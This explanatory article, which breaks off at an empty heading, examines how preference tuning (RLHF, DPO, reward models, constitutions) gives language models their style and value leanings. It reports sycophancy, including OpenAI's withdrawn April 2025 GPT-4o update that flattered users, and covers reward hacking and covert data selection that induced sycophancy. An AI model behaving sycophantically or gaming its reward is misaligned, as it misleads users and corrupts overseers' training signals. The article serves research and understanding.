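# The values and tastes that preference tuning gives to language models

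## How choices between answers become a model's style and values

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two or more responses is better. Developers do it late in building a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, when the model can already write fluently and follow instructions. Tuned models share habits of style, such as frequent lists and an agreeable tone, and they fairly consistently favour some values over others when a question calls for a value judgement. Researchers disagree about where these habits and leanings come from, and the disagreement centres on the details of the training.

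The smallest unit of preference tuning is one choice between two answers. Suppose someone asks a model about the health benefits of regular exercise. One answer names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a plain sentence, and the other gives the same three benefits as a numbered list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate a bias towards list formatting. A rater (a person, paid or volunteer, whose choices between responses serve as training data) has to pick one, and the content gives no reason to prefer either. The rater would usually pick the list. In 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two answers had list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Those answers differed in other ways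 too, so the figure does not isolate the effect of formatting.

### Before the comparison

The model that wrote the two answers was first pretrained on a very large body of text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its parameters to make the tokens that actually follow more probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Pretraining produces the base model, which is the starting point for later training. The base model can already produce both the list and the sentence, each with a probability that depends on the text it was trained on.

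Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, comes next. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts in this step for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. The model can pick up tastes here, before anyone has compared answers. For example, if the people writing the answers often use lists, the model will too.

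However, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity are hard to specify through a single correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To limit costs, the researchers had most comparisons judged only once, by a single contractor.

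A rater's choice also reflects the rater's instructions. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public preference dataset, required annotators to mark a response as only slightly better when there was a minor difference in clarity or formatting, and to prefer the shorter answer when all else was equal. Under that rule, a rater who found the two exercise answers equally good would have to choose the sentence, which is one word shorter.

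### The reward model

A reward model is a model trained on raters' choices to give any response a single score. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to question x. Then the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

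The probability that answer A is preferred to answer B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The 65.5% share for structured answers corresponds to a gap of about 0.64.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. Ouyang and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model. Training then adjusts the parameters so that chosen answers score above rejected ones, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where r is the score given to an answer to prompt x and σ is the logistic function.

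Liu and colleagues describe a simplified case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text. Training then amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. In the exercise pair, heart health appears in both answers and cancels out. The features that distinguish a list from a sentence gain a little weight, but so does everything else that happened to differ, including the phrase "mood elevation". Separating the effect of the list format from that of the other differences takes many comparisons.

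Raters' choices can't teach a model about a feature that never differs between the paired answers. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the features that do differ a dataset's *measurable preferences*, and the features that predict which answer raters chose its *expressed preferences*. In data from LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between models' answers, they found that Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) raised an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points with length held constant.

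Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes no prediction, so only differences between scores matter, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The model also assumes that each answer has one underlying reward, which raters report with some noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Other evidence suggests that the scores capture something raters share. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their contractors and predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors in the training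 set. But all the contractors worked on one project under the same instructions, and a shared response to those instructions would produce the same result.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The reward model now stands in for the rater. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this tends to find weaknesses in the reward model, meaning answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the instruction-tuned one. The training maximises

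average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of each unit of movement. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

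Here π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to question x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, r(x, y) is the reward, and Z(x) is a constant for each question that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and actual training only approximates the result. A large β keeps these factors close to one another, so the tuned model stays close to the starting model.

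Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the list and the sentence, and the list's reward is 0.64 higher. With β at 1, the tuned model picks the list 65.5% of the time, as often as the raters did. With a smaller β, it picks the list more often than they did, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Taking logarithms in the formula above and rearranging gives

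r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is awkward, because computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the question, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same question, so it cancels. What remains expresses the rater's choice through the language model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on chosen and rejected responses by minimising the average of

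−log σ(β log [π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)])

For the exercise pair, a step of DPO raises the probability of the list and lowers that of the sentence. The change is larger when the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF with PPO at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment.

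β log [π / π₀] is the implicit reward. A model trained with DPO contains a reward model, which anyone with access to the probabilities under both π and π₀ can compute. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extend the idea to any pair of language models. The log of the ratio of their probabilities is, up to a scale and a constant, the reward that would turn one into the other. They use this reward to compare the values of models from different developers.

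### Who does the judging

This mathematics does not require the judge to be a paid rater. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 articles and found that those training language models on feedback relied almost entirely on crowdworkers, though some used feedback from social media users who did not know they were acting as raters. The researchers also influence the feedback, since they write the guidelines.

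Ordinary users can also supply the judgement. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where members of the public compare models' answers, and warns that the effect of an answer's style is hard to separate from genuine preference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which rate single answers rather than compare pairs. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that together weakened the main reward signal, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The new signal was probably part of the cause, though the account does not separate its effect from that of the other adjustments.

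Another model can also judge the answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a language model receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and chooses the answer that better fits the principle. These choices are then used to train a reward model in the usual way. The researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, replaced human labels for harmlessness with judgements based on about ten principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. Anthropic still uses a similar approach, in which Claude produces training data, including rankings of possible responses, using a much longer constitution published in January 2026. It is harder to establish how much each source of judgement contributes to a current model. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as pretrained and then given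 "substantial post-training" towards the constitution's values, using data that may include users' feedback.

Preference tuning can give a model tastes that aren't in the written instructions for labellers. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model then learned to favour hedging too. Bai and colleagues point out more generally that tens of thousands of human labels are too many for anyone to summarise their combined effect, even when the labels are public. Researchers have to work out the resulting taste afterwards. Findeis et al. (2025) do this in *Inverse Constitutional AI* by compressing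 a set of recorded choices into a short list of principles.

### Writer and judge, taste and value

A model can show its taste as a writer, by how often it answers the exercise question with a list, or as a judge, by which answer it scores higher when shown both. A reward model only judges, but a chatbot can do both. Researchers call a chatbot an LLM judge when they prompt it to score or compare texts. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, favoured longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, as human raters did.

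The taste in a tuned model's implicit reward can differ from the taste in its output. Suppose the starting model answers with a list nine times in ten and with a sentence otherwise, and the reward model scores the sentence 1 point higher. With β at 1, tuning cuts the odds of a list from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, so the tuned model still writes a list 77% of the time, even though its implicit reward favours the sentence. Someone who counted lists in the output might blame preference tuning for a habit that tuning had weakened. An LLM judge's verdict can differ from both the implicit reward and the output, because it is new text written in reply to a new prompt.

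Taste here means a consistent leaning in judgements of style or artistic quality. A value orientation is a consistent leaning towards some goods over others, such as freedom over love, inferred from scores or choices. The training does not distinguish the two, because a rater's choice and the reward model's score each combine style, accuracy and moral judgement into one signal. Kirk and colleagues found that researchers also blur the two when they state their aims. InstructGPT's hedging, for example, could be read as a mannerism or as a commitment to intellectual modesty.

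### Four views of where the leanings come from

One view is that a model's leanings are the raters' own, passed on through their choices between answers. Another is that they come mainly from the pretrained model and survive the tuning. A third is that the style is a by-product of optimisation, which turns slight or accidental regularities in the data into habits that nobody wanted. The most sceptical view is that measured tastes and values are largely artefacts of how researchers question the model.

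Each of these views may be right about some leanings, but they lead to different predictions. If a leaning comes from the raters, new raters should change it even when the base model stays the same, whereas if it comes from the pretrained model, a new base model should change it even when the choices stay the same. Researchers can test the by-product view by checking whether tuned models favour a feature more strongly than the raters did, or favour one the raters did not care about. On the sceptical view, there may be no stable leaning to explain. To test this, researchers can check whether a leaning persists when they reword the question or swap the order of the options, and whether what a model says it prefers matches what it chooses.

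## The view that models take on the tastes of their raters

If tuned models take on their raters' tastes, models tuned on different raters' feedback should have different tastes. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes a direct test in which researchers fine-tuned models on feedback from one demographic group at a time. Models tuned on liberals' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' feedback, and models tuned on women's feedback produced less toxic text than those tuned on men's. The differences were small (0.049 and 0.035) and did not extend to other qualities. For example, tuning on women's feedback about toxicity did not change emotional awareness.

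There is reason to expect models to take on their raters' tastes, because when people supply the judgements, their choices are the only evidence in preference tuning of which answers are better. Developers are partly responsible for those choices, since they select the answers to compare and tell raters what to look for. On this view, a model writes in lists and avoids expressing doubt because people following instructions picked lists and confident answers. To support that claim, researchers have to find the same preferences in the raters' choices.

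### Finding tastes in recorded choices

A reward model predicts raters' choices but not the reasons for them, and researchers who test for a particular feature, such as length, miss any they didn't think to test. Movva and colleagues developed a method that derives the list of features from the data. For each pair of answers, they first converted both into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. The result records how the two answers differ, but a person could not interpret any single number in it.

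They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that rebuilds its input from a short list of features, most of which are zero for any given pair. The researchers allowed 32 features per dataset, and about four were active for an average pair. A feature's sign shows which of the two answers has more of it.

Next, GPT-5 read five pairs of answers with high values for each feature and described the concept that most clearly separated the answers, such as "uses emojis". A second model applied each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept a description only if that model's verdicts correlated significantly with the feature's values.

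The last step finds out which features predict the raters' choices, using a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, σ is the logistic function, and a, b and c are numbers that the regression fits to the data. Raters often prefer longer answers, so the length term keeps the effect of length from being attributed to other features. The researchers then converted b into the change in an answer's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature.

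They applied the method to seven datasets. LMArena supplied visitors' votes, and HH-RLHF supplied the judgements that Anthropic collected on helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM and Community Alignment both come from projects that asked people to hold conversations touching on their values. The Reddit data compares comments by their upvotes, and the remaining two are PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so the results mostly concern matters of judgement. These are some of the effects they found:

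| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in predicted win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
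| Community Alignment | Practical steps rather than advice on mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | A witty joke instead of advice | +3 |

Across the datasets, people preferred direct, relevant answers, and they preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points cut an answer's predicted win rate by 48 points. Tuned models also tend to write in these preferred ways, as we would expect if they take on their raters' tastes.

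Most other leanings depended on the dataset. LMArena's voters voted against refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, and the strongest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informal language. Both the people and the situation differed between these datasets. Someone might enjoy a joke in a Reddit thread but find the same joke irritating from an assistant, so the contrast does not show that Reddit users have a different sense of humour from PRISM's participants.

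Community Alignment's annotators probably rejected answers that brought up sustainability because those answers had little to do with the question. In the examples, someone asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and one answer suggests renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including in answers to questions where it matters.

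On average, these features recovered 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so most of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF remains unidentified. Some of it may depend on the question being answered, which the features leave out. As another check, Movva and colleagues took 5,000 choices that Community Alignment's annotators had explained in writing. They found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four most active features for the pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features.

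Raters also disagree, most of all about lists. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs, while the majority prefer lists. A model trained on everyone's choices together would learn the majority's taste, and the minority would find its answers over-formatted.

### What the pairs allow a model to learn

Raters' choices can reveal a preference for a trait only if the two answers in some pairs differ in that trait. Suppose every pair contains either two secular answers or two traditional ones. The difference z between the answers is then zero in every pair, so the choices carry no information about b, however strong the raters' views on religion and tradition.

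Developers largely determine how the answers that raters compare differ from one another. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people for conversations guided by their values, but the two datasets measure different preferences. PRISM drew answers from 21 language models, and these answers differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four answers with diverse values. Those answers share a fairly consistent style and differ in content, for example in whether they recommend famous sights or lesser-known places. A model tuned only on PRISM would therefore learn more about tone than about which kind of holiday to recommend.

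There is a complication, because answers can differ in ways that a reader would not notice. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with a method called logit-linear selection. The method starts from an instruction s that describes a trait, such as sycophancy, and gives each preference pair the weight

w = [log p(chosen | x, s) − log p(rejected | x, s)] − [log p(chosen | x) − log p(rejected | x)]

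Here p is the probability that a teacher model assigns to an answer to prompt x. The weight is high when the instruction makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers used these weights to select 25,000 pairs from 740,000 candidates. The selected pairs appear unrelated to the trait, yet DPO training on them made models more sycophantic than training on a random selection did.

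This is consistent with the rule about features that never differ, because the chosen and rejected answers did differ in the teacher's probabilities. But it means that someone who reads the pairs, or describes their features in words, may miss some of what a model can learn from them. It is also a problem for the simplest version of the view that models take on their raters' tastes. The selection changed the model's behaviour without changing any rater's choice, and this could happen even if no rater wanted a sycophantic model.

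### Putting raters' tastes into words

Findeis et al. use inverse constitutional AI to look for the principles that let a language model reproduce raters' choices as accurately as possible. A model reads each pair of outputs and the recorded choice, then proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests it on the data. It discards principles that rarely apply or do not help to reproduce the choices.

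In a trial on invented data, the method produced principles close to the hidden rules, which included preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, the principles improved accuracy little or not at all. GPT-4o already agreed strongly with the majority when simply asked which answer was better. That agreement is consistent with the view that models take on their raters' tastes, though a model could also have absorbed common tastes from its pretraining text.

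Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features from their own method and ten principles from the other for each dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did not include LMArena users' preferences for unsafe answers and for Markdown. They also tended to be broader; one, for example, was a preference for answering directly with specifics. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found something the other had missed.

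*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed list of traits, which makes groups of raters easier to compare. A language model marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and agreement between its marks and the raters' choices was scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance. In data from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena), structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, both ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. In another dataset, MultiPref, verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert annotations, 0.37 for both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. All of these groups favoured longer answers, but a developer who hired experts would get a somewhat weaker preference for length.

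Some researchers hope to reduce all such preferences to a small common set. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena. It produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which the researchers grouped and filtered down to 21 categories. Clarity was part of the explanation for 48% of choices, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and concision for 15%. The mix varied by subject. Humour and engagement hardly mattered in questions about computer science but mattered more in the arts and humanities.

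The 21 categories cover more than 89% of GPT-4o's 4,469 labels, though the paper describes this figure as the share of variation in preferences across individuals that the categories capture. Vodrahalli and colleagues checked the labels with 50 people, who saw pairs of answers and judged why somebody else had preferred one of them. The participants chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. But like GPT-4o, they were guessing at someone else's motives, so the test shows only that the explanations are plausible.

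Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, explain why the true reasons for a choice are hard to recover. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we assume that small classes mattered more than Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry model that learns from the features of the options has no such assumption built in. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a language model to suggest plausible reasons and condensed them into a few named dimensions. For moral dilemmas and films, restricting a preference model to these dimensions improved its predictions of people's later choices.

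However, 15 named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between language models' answers, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. The best possible set of 15 would have covered about seven times as much. This is consistent with the 89% figure, which concerns reasons rather than differences between texts. A short vocabulary may be enough for the reasons people give but leave out most of the differences that a reward model could learn from.

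### "Delve" and the raters' English

The most popular example of raters' influence is vocabulary. Articles on PubMed, a database of medical research, came to use "delve" 10 to 100 times more often than a few years earlier. *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, by Willison, summarises an explanation that the journalist Alex Hern offered in 2024. Companies such as OpenAI often hire raters in countries like Nigeria, where formal English has a subtly different vocabulary, and the raters' votes may carry that vocabulary into the model. This explanation is right only if preference tuning increases the use of such words, raters prefer texts that contain them, and the raters' dialect is the reason for that preference.

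The first step has good support. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and asked each to continue them. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did. The tuned model had also been through instruction tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of raters' choices, but Juzek and Ward think preference tuning is the more likely cause.

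Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts of about 105 words. Llama had written both abstracts in each pair from the same notes, but one contained more of the words that tuning had promoted. After careless participants were excluded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 judgements favoured the abstract with more of these words. This corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10 in the Bradley–Terry model. Training would have to amplify this slight preference a great deal to explain an 85-fold rise in "nuanced".

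The result for "nuanced" does not fit the theory well. Participants chose the abstract with more of the promoted words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and suggest that the word may have stood out to readers. The experiment did not directly test "delve", because they had removed every abstract that contained it or other notorious examples.

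Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, asked 201 participants in India to compare abstracts with and without 21 overused words. Overall, the participants had no significant preference, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Some of them may already have associated the word with ChatGPT, which the raters of early models could not have done. Juzek and Ward also searched collections of different varieties of English and found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any of them. Most of these collections hold only about a million words, so the search could have missed a difference in how often a rare word is used.

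Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, used a natural experiment. Scale AI, which supplies raters to many AI companies, closed its annotation platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi measured how closely each model's two-word sequences matched samples of Nigerian and American English. The two base models had similar results. After tuning, Llama 2 was closer to Nigerian English, while Llama 3.1 was slightly further from it. The tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions, as formal Nigerian English tends to.

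This is the best evidence that dialect has an influence, but it is indirect. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian raters, and Meta also changed other parts of the tuning between the two releases. The Nigerian sample contains only written English, while the sequences typical of the American sample include "do you" and "I was", which suggest conversation or storytelling as much as nationality. Formal writing from any country might have given a similar result.

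The counts for "delve" are too low to show whether Nigerian raters are the main cause of the models' use of the word. It was about four times as frequent in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but the Nigerian sample contained only five uses. The tuned Llama 2 used it 7 times in about 224,000 two-word sequences, and the tuned Llama 3.1 12 times in about 244,000. If Nigerian raters were the main cause, the model that probably had them should use the word more.

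In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news articles in 34 languages with the human originals. In 24 of those languages, the model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasise". *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If tuning relies mostly on English data, the English words a model uses too often should turn up in other languages as translations or formal near-equivalents. This is consistent with a taste acquired in preference tuning, but it doesn't require the taste to come from any particular dialect.

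The first half of the popular explanation is therefore plausible, but the second half is unproven. Juzek and Ward mention simpler possibilities. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may also treat a scholarly word as a sign of quality, wherever they grew up.

### What developers contribute

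InstructGPT's contractors apparently rewarded hedging, while HH-RLHF's raters marked down answers that expressed uncertainty. The developers' instructions may explain this difference, though the raters and the answers they judged also differed. Similarly, HelpSteer2's rule of breaking ties in favour of the shorter answer would work against the usual preference for longer ones.

Written constitutions give developers more direct influence, because a model applies the principles without raters in between. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude sets a standard of honesty that rules out white lies, even though many people would welcome one. However, a published document shows what the developer wanted but not whether the model learned it.

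An experiment by Findeis et al. suggests how far written principles can change the choices of a model that judges answers. They reversed all the choices in AlpacaEval, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, and extracted principles from the reversed data. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the principles and 66% with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance. A capable judge can evidently follow a taste opposed to its own, but GPT-4o still disagreed with a third of the reversed choices, either because the principles were incomplete or because it kept some of its original taste.

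Developers also decide how post-training as a whole is designed. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, and repeated each question eight times. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. Both models descend from the same base model, and DeepSeek produced v3.2 through further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. The difference must therefore come from something DeepSeek did after pretraining the base model, though not necessarily from raters.

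Some of these influences are accidental. Findeis and colleagues recount in *Feedback Forensics* that OpenAI's models began to mention goblins too often because of flaws in their personality training.

### Correlations, mixtures and earlier training

The features that predict raters' choices are correlated with those choices but may not cause them. Raters may have been responding to something else that tends to accompany a feature, as the sustainability example suggests. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the raters' choices. But this weakens the claim that the model has taken on the raters' taste, since a model could learn to avoid environmental topics from raters who had nothing against them.

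Developers also commonly combine datasets. The raters in LMArena and HH-RLHF have opposite preferences about refusing harmful requests, but a reward model trained on both datasets gives each answer a single score. That score depends partly on how many pairs come from each dataset, and it may reflect a compromise that matches neither group's preferences.

Changing the recorded choices can nevertheless have a large effect. On LMArena, the feature for refusals was strongest in pairs where one model had correctly refused a harmful request and the other had complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of these pairs and used the edited data to train reward models based on Llama 3.2. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% with the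 original choices to 46.2% with 1,000 swaps. Performance on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not measurably fall.

The prompts, answers and starting model stayed the same, so the swapped choices must account for the gain. This is stronger evidence that models take on their raters' tastes than any of the correlations, although it concerns a reward model and not a chatbot tuned with one. It also shows how easily a developer can overrule the raters once it knows what they prefer.

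Models pick up some favourites before preference tuning, during supervised fine-tuning. The models in Parikh's census chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to "pick a word". Parikh traced the word through OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The base model never chose it in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, and preference tuning with DPO then halved its share to 7%. A simulated random-word tool in the fine-tuning data returned "serendipity" more often than any other word, but only 21 times, and Parikh does not establish that this was the cause. Two smaller models never produced the word at any stage, so the evidence that it came from fine-tuning is limited to one model.

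The wider census supports the same conclusion. OLMo's answers matched the most popular answer across all models 23% of the time before fine-tuning, 54% after it and 58% after DPO. Part of the first increase reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that the base model gave to only the handful of answers that were most popular across the census. In 68% of the categories, the base model already gave the highest probability to the overall favourite.

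## The view that the pretrained model supplies the values

Many of the favourite answers in Parikh's census began in the base model, and values may begin there too. On this view, raters' choices only strengthen or weaken leanings the model already learned from its pretraining text.

The formula for the tuned model gives one reason to expect its values to come from pretraining, since the starting model's leanings carry over unless the reward offsets them. Suppose a starting model, asked to name the greatest thing ever, answers "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 6%. If raters have no preference between the two, the tuned model keeps the ten-to-one ratio. With β at 1, the two answers would become equally likely only if the reward for "freedom" were 2.3 higher than the reward for "love". Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would have to choose "freedom" over "love" 91% of the time to produce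 that gap.

Pretraining also influences the tuned model's values through the reward model, which itself starts from a language model. Few preference pairs are likely to compare a response that favors freedom with one that favors love. Where the pairs give no guidance, the reward model's score must depend largely on what it learned in pretraining, from many orders of magnitude more text than the preference data contains.

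Some researchers extend the argument from single values to a model's whole character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises the persona selection model of Marks et al. (2026). In this theory, a language model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and researchers can strengthen a trait by pushing the activity in that direction. Vectors extracted early in pretraining still worked on the finished model, and the paper concludes that later training "only tunes its volume". That tuning still matters a great deal, because almost any language model can write flattery, but raters may determine how often it does.

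### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a direct way to see what a reward model favours, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 in those built on Llama 3, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of code. Sorting the tokens by score gives the best and worst possible one-token answers without sampling text from a model.

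One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and "wonder" and "hope" also came near the top. The one based on Llama put "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. It preferred "freedom" to "LOVE" only slightly, with scores of 3.36 and 3.25, which mean a 53% chance of preferring "freedom" if read as Bradley–Terry rewards. The gap was wider in the Gemma-based model, where "freedom" is not among the top twenty tokens. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code, though both also gave very low scores to some names for minority groups.

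Two models can differ for many reasons, so the researchers compared the rankings of ten. They tested whether four factors predicted how similar two models' rankings would be: whether the models shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size, and how close they stood on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Each factor predicted similarity alone. When the researchers combined all four, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the predictive power. The effect of the base model, at p < 0.10, fell short of the usual threshold for significance, so the evidence for inherited values was at this stage suggestive at best.

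The reward models also tended to give higher scores to common English words, whether the question asked for the best thing ever or the worst. Raters have no obvious reason to prefer common words, and the researchers suspected that the effect carried over from pretraining, where frequent words are more probable. After they controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question but in only two for the "best" question.

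### Agency and communion

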